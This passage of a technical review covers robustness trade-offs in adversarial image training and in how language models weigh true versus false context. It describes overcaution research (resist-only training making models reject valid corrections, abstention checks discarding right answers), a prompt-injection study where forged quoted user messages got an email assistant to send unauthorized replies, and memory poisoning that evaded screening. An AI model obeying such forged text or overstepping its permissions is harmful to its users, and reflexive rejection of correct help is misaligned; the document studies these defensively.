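| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
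| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The usual attack limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and the closest training images from different classes are about 54 steps apart. Every dataset met the requirement once Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

The proof shows that a good classifier exists but not that anyone could learn it. That classifier relies on a list of every possible picture in each class, and Yang and colleagues note that comparing an input with the nearest training picture is a different rule. They also acknowledge that they measured finite collections, so the full classes could be closer together than the samples they measured.

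This second limitation is serious because data from Tsipras and colleagues' example would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features that each vary with a standard deviation of 1, two examples typically differ by about 5 in at least one feature, while the attack shifts features by only 0.06. The classes would therefore look far apart, even though the theorem shows that no classifier can be highly accurate both with and without the attack. Yang and colleagues reply that the full distribution in that example does not meet their condition, because its bell curves overlap. That is correct, but for photographs they too have only samples, not the full distribution. The measured distances rule out one simple reason for a trade-off, that nearly identical pictures carry different labels.

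### Why trained networks miss such a classifier

Yang and colleagues examined one possible failure of training, that a network's output changes too sharply when the input moves slightly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the output about 16 times smoother than ordinary training did, and TRADES made it smoother still, so a lack of smoothness explains at most part of the lost accuracy on clean inputs.

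The other failure is poor generalization, meaning that what a network learns from training pictures doesn't carry over to new ones. An ordinary network scored 100% on clean training pictures and 93.8% on clean test pictures, while an adversarially trained one scored 99.8% and 83.5%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network scored about 93% on training pictures but only 43.5% on test pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalization as the difficulty and stresses the amount of training data.

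Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On images of house numbers, it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The network's clean accuracy was still 2.6 points below the 96.7% of an ordinary network with dropout. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and for plain adversarial training dropout raised only clean accuracy.

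Network size also matters. On handwritten digits, TRADES with a heavy weight on stability lowered a small network's standard accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%. The same training did not lower a larger network's standard accuracy, which was 99.5% after ordinary training and 99.6% after TRADES, with 98.7% under attack. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives scores for three sizes of one robust design on the same 1,000 pictures. Standard accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.8% and robust accuracy from 43.1% to 49.6% as the model grew from 26 million to 104 million adjustable parameters. The gain in standard accuracy is small for a sample of that size, but the larger models improved in robust accuracy without losing standard accuracy.

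Distance between raw images may also be the wrong measure, since a network classifies by its internal features. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) found that the classes were not well separated in this feature space for any training method, dataset or network it examined. Better training might separate them, but large pixel differences between classes do not guarantee that it will.

### What more computing power could achieve

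Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more data could take CIFAR-10 classifiers. In 238 training runs, they varied the network's size, the number of training pictures and the quality of those pictures, which image generators had produced. For perfect synthetic pictures, their fitted formula for the training loss is

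$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the runs. Larger networks shrink the $A$ term and more data shrinks the $B$ term, but nothing removes $E$.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had used networks too large for the amount of data. With the same amount of computing, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more pictures reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about a point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. With more computing, robust accuracy reached 73.7% and standard accuracy 93.7%. The two earlier networks trained with robust self-training had scored lower on both measures.

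Further progress by scale alone looks impractical. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, roughly the human level, and that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about a billion times as many as the best network needed, and it would take 25,000 of the H100 processors that AI companies used in 2024 some 3,000 years. The estimate assumes the training method stays the same, so it does not apply to a more efficient one, and it does not forecast clean accuracy.

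To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to classify them. A picture counted as valid if two of the four, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. By this standard, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the whole test set, no longer showed the labeled object. Some had become unrecognizable. For 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network.

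Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%, assuming they would correctly classify every attacked picture that the network got right. Three viewers from the same team are weak evidence for a human standard, and CIFAR-10 pictures are small and blurry. Still, part of the missing robust accuracy evidently comes from invalid pictures in the test.

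The altered pictures also weaken the argument from distance. For nearly 3% of test pictures, a change of 8 steps was enough to make most viewers see another class, although the closest photographs from different classes may be 54 steps apart. In those cases the attack destroys the evidence for the original label, much as in the examples where the loss of accuracy is inherent. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such pictures too. A network trained to give these pictures their original labels is learning errors, which may be one cause of its lower accuracy on clean pictures.

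### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly try to avoid training on attacks that lower clean accuracy without making the network more robust. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) leave the most important pixels of each training picture unaltered, so that the network can still learn fragile features there. In tests, the attacker may change every pixel.

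Other methods select pictures instead of pixels. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that attack strength on training pictures near the decision boundary hardly affects robustness but does affect clean accuracy. They therefore use weaker attacks on those pictures, and also train the network's output to change gradually between altered versions of the same picture. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the attack strength at random from several levels and includes clean pictures more often than any single level of attack.

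In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adjust only about 5% of a pretrained network's parameters, the ones that respond most to attacks. They mainly aim to save memory and state that the trade-off remains.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with the 8-step limit. For the methods that vary the attack by picture or at random, the ordinary accuracies are Bunzel's baselines for the same architectures. The other papers report their own baselines.

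| What the method restricts | Network | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, plain adversarial → new method | Robust accuracy, plain adversarial → new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked pixels | ResNet-18 | 91.7% | 74.4% → 82.3% | 28.4% → 35.1% |
| Attacked pixels | WideResNet-34 | 93.6% | 83.9% → 86.1% | 45.5% → 36.5% |
| Attacks near the boundary | ResNet-18 | 93.0% | 82.9% → 83.7% | 46.7% → 47.9% |
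| Attacks near the boundary | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | 87.5% → 87.5% | 51.0% → 51.8% |
| Share of strong attacks | ResNet-18 | 93.0% | – → 92.8% | – → 44.9% |
| Share of strong attacks | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | – → 94.6% | – → 46.6% |
| Adjusted parameters | ViT-B | 96.3% | 85.0% → 82.6% | 41.2% → 41.6% |

Sparing important pixels improved both standard and robust accuracy on the smaller network, where plain adversarial training had performed poorly. On the larger network, it raised standard accuracy by 2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 9, so it still traded one for the other. Using weaker attacks near the decision boundary improved both, but by about a point or less, and still left a loss of 8 to 9 points on clean images.

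Varying the strength of the attack during training comes closest to removing the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The wide network loses only 1.4 points, compared with 7.9 for the 2017 network, at about the same robust accuracy. However, papers test with attacks of different strength, and a harsher test could lower the robust figure. The baseline is also borrowed, and an ordinary network with the same training schedule might beat it, which would make the clean loss larger. The wide network is also far less robust than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. Training on fewer clean pictures raised robust accuracy from 46.6% to 48.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 94.2%, so some trade-off remains.

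Bunzel's yearly averages show the longer trend on ImageNet, where the attack limit is 4 steps. On clean pictures, robust classifiers from 2020 scored on average 30 points below the best ordinary classifier of the time, and those from 2024 scored 13.7 points below. Much of that gap comes from the robust classifiers' weaker architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, they scored 8.5 points lower on average over all years. One robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, but Bunzel took the baseline from an older training recipe, which may explain the lead.

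The gap has therefore narrowed a great deal but has not closed everywhere. It is gone for rotations and for handwritten digits with a large enough network, and it may be small on CIFAR-10 for a classifier of moderate robustness. This supports the view that most of the early loss came from limited data and imperfect training, but it doesn't prove that the remaining loss will disappear too. The gap is widest on CIFAR-100, which divides 50,000 training pictures among a hundred classes, giving each class a tenth as many as in CIFAR-10. The ten most robust classifiers there average 74.9% on clean pictures, 21 points below the best ordinary one. A shortage of data is a plausible reason, but a hundred classes are also harder to tell apart, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

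## When true and false context look alike

An image classifier should ignore all changes within a set limit only if none of them can alter the right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test digits, it would give the right label even if pixels changed by up to 40% of the range from black to white. They then altered digits by hand within that limit so that people usually read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these pictures.

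In text, a small change to the words that carry the answer often changes the correct response. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about the minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997. A true note gives $4.25, and a false one is the same sentence with $5.15. A model that never changed its answer would resist the false note but get no help from the true one. Training a model to distrust text therefore has to teach it which notes to follow.

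### The ideal policy

Suppose the model's own answer differs from the one given in a note. Let $o$ be the model's whole input, including the question and the note's wording and source. The model is right with probability $P(\text{note right} \mid o)$ if it follows the note and $P(\text{own answer right} \mid o)$ if it keeps its own answer. Total accuracy is the average over all inputs, so the best policy chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right on each input.

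With two possible answers, this becomes a comparison of two numbers. Say the model is confident in answer A with probability $p$, and an independent source that is right with probability $r$ says B. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r},$$

which exceeds 1 exactly when $r > p$. A model that is 70% sure should switch for a source that is right 80% of the time, and should then be about 63% sure of B. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, use this rule to define the correct action in their tests.

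The same threshold holds with more possible answers if the wrong ones are equally likely. An attacker can do better by choosing the wrong answer to which the model already assigns the highest probability. Suppose the model assigns 70% to A and 20% to B, and the source always gives B when it is wrong about a question whose answer is A. When the source gives B, switching to B improves the model's chance of being right only if the source is right more than 78% of the time.

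The value of $r$ comes from knowledge about the source. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes this explicit for claims that state a probability, such as that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. If the source is right with probability 80% and its claim is otherwise uninformative, the best prediction for heads is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 82%. Without an assumption like this about the source, there is no single correct way to respond to the claim.

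No fixed rule such as "trust the context" or "trust memory" can match this policy, and *Task Matters* (2025) finds that both can do harm. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference between two experiments' results to the quality of the evidence. In one, models kept their memorized answer 47% of the time after a simple swap of names in a passage. In the other, models followed fluent contrary passages 96% of the time. However, the experiments date from 2021 and 2024, and newer models may also behave differently.

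### A worked example

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on its own and receives notes that are right 80% of the time. It either adopts a note's answer or ignores the note. A check flags 90% of false notes and 10% of true ones, and the model ignores the flagged notes.

| Policy | Accuracy with a true note | Accuracy with a false note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every note | 70% | 70% | 70% |
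| Follow every note | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Follow unflagged notes | 97% | 63% | 90.2% |

Ignoring every note lowers accuracy on true notes by 30 points, while ignoring only the notes that the check flags lowers it by 3. Given what the check can detect, ignoring only flagged notes is also the best policy, because the model is right 70% of the time on its own, while 97% of unflagged notes and only 31% of flagged notes are true.

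The calculation assumes that the model alone is right on 70% of questions, whether the note is true or false. If false notes cluster on hard questions, ignoring them gains less. Suppose the model alone is right on 40% of the questions that come with false notes and on 77.5% of the others, which still averages 70%. With the same check, overall accuracy is then 85.4%.

In general, let $m$ be the share of notes that are false, $t$ the share of true notes that the model follows, and $f$ the share of false notes that it follows. Then

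$$\text{accuracy} = p + (1-m)(1-p)\,t - m\,p\,f.$$

The ideal is $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, which would give 94% here. How close a model can come depends on how different true and false notes look.

### Overlap and the forced part of the cost

Consider every possible test that passes some notes and fails others. Let $D$ be the largest difference any test can achieve between the share of true notes that pass and the share of false ones. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 when true and false notes look exactly alike and 1 when they never do. Every policy obeys

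$$t - f \le D.$$

If a developer requires the model to reject 90% of false notes, $f$ is 0.1 and $t$ can be at most $D + 0.1$. This forces a loss on true notes only to the extent that the two kinds of note overlap. With the numbers above, the unavoidable loss is 3 points when $D$ is 0.8, 12 points when it is 0.5, and 27 points when it is 0.

The same reasoning limits how well machine-written text can be detected. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that the best detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one, is at most $\tfrac12 + D - \tfrac12 D^2$, where $D$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of machine and human text. For $D = 0.5$, the limit is 0.875. The theorem does not establish how large $D$ is for any real collection of texts.

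It also applies to one text at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that small differences add up over many samples. If single texts differ by $\delta$, the distance for $n$ independent texts is at least $1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 texts, it is at least 0.98. A long record can therefore reveal an unreliable source even when no single note would. But the proof assumes independent samples, and an attacker can open a new account or stay honest until the attack.

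Attackers can also raise the overlap by imitating honest sources. If half of the false notes in the worked example became indistinguishable from true ones, the check would catch only half of all false notes, and total accuracy would fall from 90.2% to 84.6%. If all of them did, accuracy would fall to 79%, which is lower than the 80% from following every note without the check.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) shows how quickly an attacker can make false context pass for true. The email assistant in the study, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was allowed to read messages but not send them. Emails that simply claimed it had authority to reply got it to do so in 0.67% of cases. When the same model acted as the attacker and rewrote the emails for up to 15 rounds, with feedback on each attempt, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.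 It most often forged an earlier message from the user inside the quoted thread. The assistant had flagged a plain email as an attack, but it read the forged quote as the user's own instruction.

### What the impossibility results prove

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that when an agent can't distinguish a legitimate request from one an attacker has faked, its error rates on the two add up to 100%. Both might be emails saying that the department head has approved a refund, for example. Whatever its policy, the agent acts with the same probability $a$ in both cases, so it carries out the attack with probability $a$ and blocks the legitimate request with probability $1-a$.

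This is the case $D = 0$, and the proof is sound for any pair that fits the description. It does not show that every deployment has such pairs, because that depends on what the agent can verify. For example, an agent that can look up the approval in the company's records can tell the two situations apart.

Two other theorems do not imply any particular cost on clean inputs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) considers a model that receives trusted instructions and outside text as one stream and decides from the content alone which parts are commands. It proves that training cannot guarantee a correct separation against an attacker who chooses the text. A model that failed once in a million attempts would be consistent with this result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a limit on detectors that involves infinitely many errors.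 But infinitely many errors among infinitely many possible outputs can still be very rare in use, and the paper states that its result gives no lower bound on average error.

### Verification and trusted origins

A small amount of trusted information can resolve an ambiguity that no amount of untrusted data can. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study a learner that must estimate a quantity, such as an average, from data of which only a fraction is real. If half the data are fake and have the same distribution as the real data except for a large shift, the learner cannot tell which half is real. It can still produce a short list of candidate estimates that includes a good one. A few verified data points are then enough to choose from the list, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length. The chosen estimate can be no better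 than the best candidate on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough candidates.

These results also depend on harmful fake data being detectable. Fake numbers that resemble the real ones barely change an average, and those that would change it a lot form a separate cluster that the learner can find. This doesn't hold for text, where a false sentence can look just like a true one and still reverse the answer.

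Checking the text alone therefore may not help. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 plainly worded false statements to an AI agent's stored memory, about 1.2% of the total. Accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A screening system that caught 83% of planted instructions in another test rejected none of the 360, because the statements contained no instruction to detect and the system had nothing to compare them with.

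The agent recorded the channel each memory came through, and Karunanidhi tried ranking memories from untrusted channels lower. The original penalty was too small to have a measurable effect. A larger one raised accuracy under attack to 47.5%. But in a test with no false statements, where the correct evidence itself came through an untrusted channel, the larger penalty cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% because it discarded everything from that channel. Recording the channel helps distinguish true context from false only if the channel correlates with truth. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted channels, but has not tested this.

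Attackers may also try to disguise a note's origin, for instance by getting the agent to summarize the note in its own words. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proves, for a formal model of an agent's memory, that attackers can fool rules based on content or on a history inferred from content. In that model, security requires recording the origin when the memory is written. The guarantee covers consequential actions but not false statements that merely bias an answer.

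A model can also report a note's claim and name its source, rather than adopting or ignoring the note. The user still has to judge the claim, but has the information to do so. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) sets trust by channel and instructs the model to attribute facts that only a less trusted source supplies. An unmodified 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model attributed 92% of such facts under this system, up from 0%. The whole system, which also strips commands from untrusted text, lowered quality on clean tasks by about 4%.

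### How well models tell the difference

MisleadQA tests six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions. Each question comes with a correct note and two misleading ones that support the same wrong answer. The rates below cover only questions that a model had answered correctly without any note.

| Misleading note | Nebraska example (question about 1997) | Wrong answer chosen, misleading note alone | Wrong answer chosen, correct note also present |
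|---|---|---|---|
| False, in scope | The wage was $5.15 on January 1, 1997 | 75.4% | 21.0% |
| True, out of scope | The wage was $5.15 on January 1, 1998 | 29.3% | 0.9% |

Bad judgment explains only part of the 75.4%. The false note looks exactly like a true one, and the model can check it only against its own memory. If notes are usually right and the model's memory is unreliable, following the note can be the best policy, even though it gives the wrong answer here.

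The out-of-scope note is different because it openly states the wrong year, so a model can reject it using only the text and the question. Models still chose the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and none of these errors was unavoidable because true and false context looked alike. When Wang, Chu and colleagues asked the models directly whether such a note applied to the question, they correctly said no only 62.4% of the time. Even when they said no, they chose the note's answer 20.3% of the time when the note came alone. One model, OLMo-2 13B, raises the 29.3% average a good deal, and the other five chose the wrong answer 20.6% of the time. Some of the original correct answers were probably guesses as well. On a subset of 200 questions, counting only those a model got right under three different orderings of the options lowered the out-of-scope rate from 27.7% to 18.4%.

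The order of the notes also mattered, although it doesn't indicate which one is true. The false note prevailed 3.9% of the time when the correct note came first and 38.1% of the time when the false note came first.

Correct notes raised accuracy on all questions from 47.9% to 98.7%, so the models adopted them on about 97% of the questions they had been getting wrong. They adopted false notes on about 75% of the questions they had been getting right. The difference is 22 points, compared with 80 for the invented check in the worked example. This comparison is rough because the 97% and 75% rates come from different questions.

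Telling models to be more careful helped partly by making them answer less often. Wang, Chu and colleagues told models to use only notes that apply, and to choose "insufficient information" if none did. Wrong answers from out-of-scope notes fell by about half, to 15.1%, but accuracy when the only note was correct also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) built explicit checks for three smaller models. When instructed to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage supported a planted wrong answer. One check made the models abstain if their answer conflicted with the one they gave without any passages. It reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also made the models abstain on 49.8% of the questions they had answered correctly from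 good passages.

Using those figures as flag rates in the worked example gives a total accuracy of 80.2%, almost the same as following every note. A gentler check, in which a second model looked for passages that contradicted the first model's memory, abstained on 31.0% of the good cases and let through 14.0% of the misleading ones. Those rates would give a total accuracy of 84.6%. The check failed when the first model's memory and the planted passage contained the same mistake, which violates the assumption that the two err independently.

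### Training on the wrong mixture

Training can also make a model worse at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Many methods against sycophancy reward a model for resisting pressure that comes without reasons and for accepting reasoned claims, whether or not the source is reliable. Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with different weights on accepting claims. As the weight increased, acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, while rejection of sources no better than chance fell from 85% to 0%. The untrained model had accepted 67% of the reliable sources and rejected 52% of the useless ones, and no weight reproduced that combination.

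When the training examples stated each source's reliability and rewarded the model for switching only if $r > p$, the share of correct decisions rose from 64% to 84%. But when a source misstated its own reliability and an independent audit gave the true figure, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. It had learned to rely on the figure a source gives for itself, which an attacker can choose.

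The mixture of true and false notes in training matters as well. From the accuracy formula, following a note with appearance $o$ pays when

$$\frac{P(o \mid \text{true})}{P(o \mid \text{false})} > \frac{m\,p}{(1-m)(1-p)}.$$

The right-hand side rises with $m$, the share of false notes, so a model trained on too many false notes will require stronger evidence in use than it should. Suppose true and false notes look identical and half of the training notes are false. The best policy in training is to ignore every note, which scores 70%, because following them all would score only 50%. In use, where 80% of notes are true, ignoring them still scores 70%, while following them all would score 80%.

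A check that separates true notes from false ones well makes the error much less serious. With the check from the worked example, the best policy stays the same for any share of false notes in training between about 5% and 79%. Below that range the model would learn to follow even flagged notes, and above it to ignore even unflagged ones. A model trained only on false notes always learns to ignore notes.

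A developer who knows the share of true notes in both training and use can, in principle, make a simple correction. If the odds that a note is true are 1 to 1 in training and 4 to 1 in use, the developer multiplies the model's odds by 4. This works only if the model's odds are accurate and if true and false notes each look the same in training as in use. Real training may not produce such accurate odds, but the direction of the error matches what Yang and Yeung observed. When too many examples rewarded keeping the original answer, Llama-3.1-8B moved toward never changing it.

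The training share influences which policy the model learns, and the break-even share can then be used to judge whether that policy's benefits outweigh the performance it loses on clean inputs.

### Warranted updates and correct ones

Even the ideal policy sometimes abandons a right answer. If a source is right 90% of the time, following it is still the best decision on the available evidence in the one case out of ten where it is wrong. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) makes the same point about its test, in which every source gives a wrong answer but some claim 90% reliability.

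Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measure whether an update is warranted without using the correct answer. They ask a model how likely an outcome $X$ is, and how likely some evidence $E$ would be with and without it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to $X$ after seeing the evidence:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}.$$

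They compare this with the model's actual estimate when the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. They count any further shift when the opinion is the user's as sycophancy.

Suppose a model's starting estimate for $X$ is 60%, and it rates the evidence as 80% likely if $X$ is true and 40% likely if not. The evidence should raise its estimate to 75%. If its estimate is 65% from the evidence alone and 74% when the prompt adds that the user believes $X$, the user's opinion has brought it closer to the right figure. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy can reduce error in models that react too weakly to evidence, which they describe as being right for the wrong reason. Models that already reacted too strongly mostly became less accurate by this standard.

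The method tests whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, so a model with consistent but false beliefs can do well. Treating the user's extra influence as sycophancy also assumes that users know no more than third parties. That may be wrong when the question is about the user's own life or profession.

Most distrust training instead judges a changed answer by whether it is correct. This can still teach the ideal policy if the notes are a representative mixture, because warranted updates are right more often than the answers they replace. In the worked example, 74 of every 100 notes pass the check, and 72 of those are true. A training set of only misleading notes drops the 72 true notes and keeps the 2 false ones, so in every example where a note passes the check, following it is a mistake.

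## Training only on misleading examples teaches models to reject correct help

Training that rewards a model only for resisting users or hints often makes it reject correct advice, as expected from the argument about one-sided training sets. The size of the effect varies widely. In published experiments, accuracy with correct help fell by less than 3 points in one small model and by almost 48 points in a large one. At least one method trained on misleading cases seems to have avoided most of this loss.

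### A method that leaves out useful opinions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the true claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment and the false claim that it is not. They added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, then trained Flan-PaLM, a Google model that follows instructions, to judge the claim correctly regardless of the professor's opinion. The aim resembles that of consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without an added cue.

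Before training, they removed every claim that the model misjudged when no opinion came with it. They reasoned that a model can't learn that truth is independent of opinion if it doesn't know the truth, and might instead learn to answer at random. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter version did behave erratically.

The best policy on such data is to ignore the user completely, because the professor's opinion is independent of whether the claim is true. The filter also removes every claim where the model was wrong and a user could have corrected it. Some of the professors are correct, so the examples are not all misleading, but none of them rewards the model for accepting a valid correction.

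The main test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, which the user claimed to believe. Before the training, models that rejected the sums when the user gave no opinion tended to agree with them when the user did. After the training, the three larger models were almost always right, with or without the user's opinion, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum.

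Wei and colleagues tested their models on clean inputs with no added context and found little or no loss in performance. Scores on two standard collections of exam and reasoning questions changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 points. Another 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training without the synthetic data changed them by between −3.6 and +0.7 points, so the small losses don't indicate that the synthetic data did harm. The training mixture contained one part ordinary instruction data to five parts synthetic data, and the ordinary data probably helped to preserve these abilities.

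Wei and colleagues did not test whether the trained models would still listen to a user who was right. Every sum in the main test was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. They tried true sums in a preliminary experiment, but the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize them as true even when no user gave an opinion.

### Users who know the right answer

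Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on three 7-billion-parameter models in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly, added a user's tentative suggestion of the correct answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. One of the methods they compared was supervised fine-tuning on the kind of data Wei and colleagues used.

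Their own method, SMART, trains the model's reasoning. A search program first explores different lines of reasoning for each question, trying more alternatives wherever the model is uncertain. Each step then earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer:

$$r_{\text{step}} = H(Y^* \mid \text{steps so far}) - H(Y^* \mid \text{steps so far, plus this one}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers $Y^*$. A correct final answer earns a further reward, and reinforcement learning then makes the better-rewarded reasoning more likely. The final reward matters because a step that made the model confident of a wrong answer would also reduce its entropy.

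The table shows results on the acceptance test alongside accuracy on questions that contain a user's false belief. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, rewards only the final answer in this comparison.

| Method | Mistral: valid corrections accepted | Mistral: accuracy despite a false belief | Qwen2.5: valid corrections accepted | Qwen2.5: accuracy despite a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
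| No training, ordinary prompt | not measured | 8.1% | not measured | 11.5% |
| No training, told to reason step by step | 60.9% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy | 27.4% | 23.8% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
| GRPO | 35.9% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| SMART | 64.8% | 42.6% | 79.6% | 50.3% |

Llama 2, the third model, accepted 35.2% of valid corrections after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 72.1% with SMART. All three supervised models therefore rejected more than half of the valid corrections, and they still accepted most false beliefs.

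High acceptance alone proves little, because every user in that test was right and a model that always gave in would score 100%. Qwen2.5 came close to this with the step-by-step prompt. It accepted 73.3% of valid corrections but was right on only 7.5% of the questions with a false belief. SMART did well on both tests.

As Beigi and colleagues describe them, SMART's training cases consist of right answers that a user challenges and questions that contain a user's mistake. The cases include no valid corrections, yet the trained models accepted most valid corrections. This is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that training on misleading examples makes models reject correct help. Perhaps a model that learns to work out the answer again can recognize a good suggestion, while one that learns only which response to give learns to disagree as a shortcut.

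Beigi and colleagues don't give an acceptance rate for the untrained models with an ordinary prompt, so nobody can calculate how much each method reduced acceptance. The supervised method may also work poorly on models of this size, since Wei and colleagues' smallest model failed. SMART also lowered Llama 2's and Qwen2.5's scores on plain questions in programming, general knowledge and arithmetic by 0.6 to 2.9 points.

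### Dialogues with right and wrong partners

A more direct experiment keeps the training method fixed and varies the kind of example. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes generating examples by having two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions. Each model first answers alone. They then alternate for up to four turns, and at each turn the speaker writes several replies under different instructions. Some instructions are to persuade its partner with logic, emotion or a show of expertise. Others are to stick to its answer at all costs, or to defer to its partner as the greater expert.

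Since every reply can lead to several others, the conversation forms a tree. A reply $y$ gets one point if its own answer is correct, plus all the points of the replies that follow from it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{children}(y)} s(y').$$

Suppose a model correctly replies "I disagree, it was 1931", and both possible continuations also end in the right answer, so the reply scores 3. The alternative, "You're right, it was 1998", is wrong, and only one of its two continuations ends in the right answer, so it scores 1. The two replies form a preference pair that favors the first, which rewards resisting the partner. In other pairs the partner is right, so the preferred reply accepts the partner's answer.

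Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three versions of each model, using supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and then DPO. The resist-only version was trained only on pairs whose preferred reply resists persuasion, and the accept-only version only on pairs whose preferred reply gives way. The balanced version, which they call Persuasion-Balanced Training, used equal numbers of both. All three used the same number of examples, and each result is the average of three training runs.

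The table's two middle columns come from new dialogues in which the partner tries to persuade the model to abandon a right answer or adopt one. The last two columns show accuracy on other trivia questions before and after a user says "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Model and training | Right answer, partner is wrong | Wrong answer, partner is right | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it |
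|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 27.1% | 59.2% | 61.6% | 34.4% |
| Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| Accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 54.2% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 52.4% |
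| Mistral-7B, original | 25.3% | 65.6% | 53.5% | 31.9% |
| Resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 38.6% | 37.8% |
| Accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 50.0% | 47.4% |

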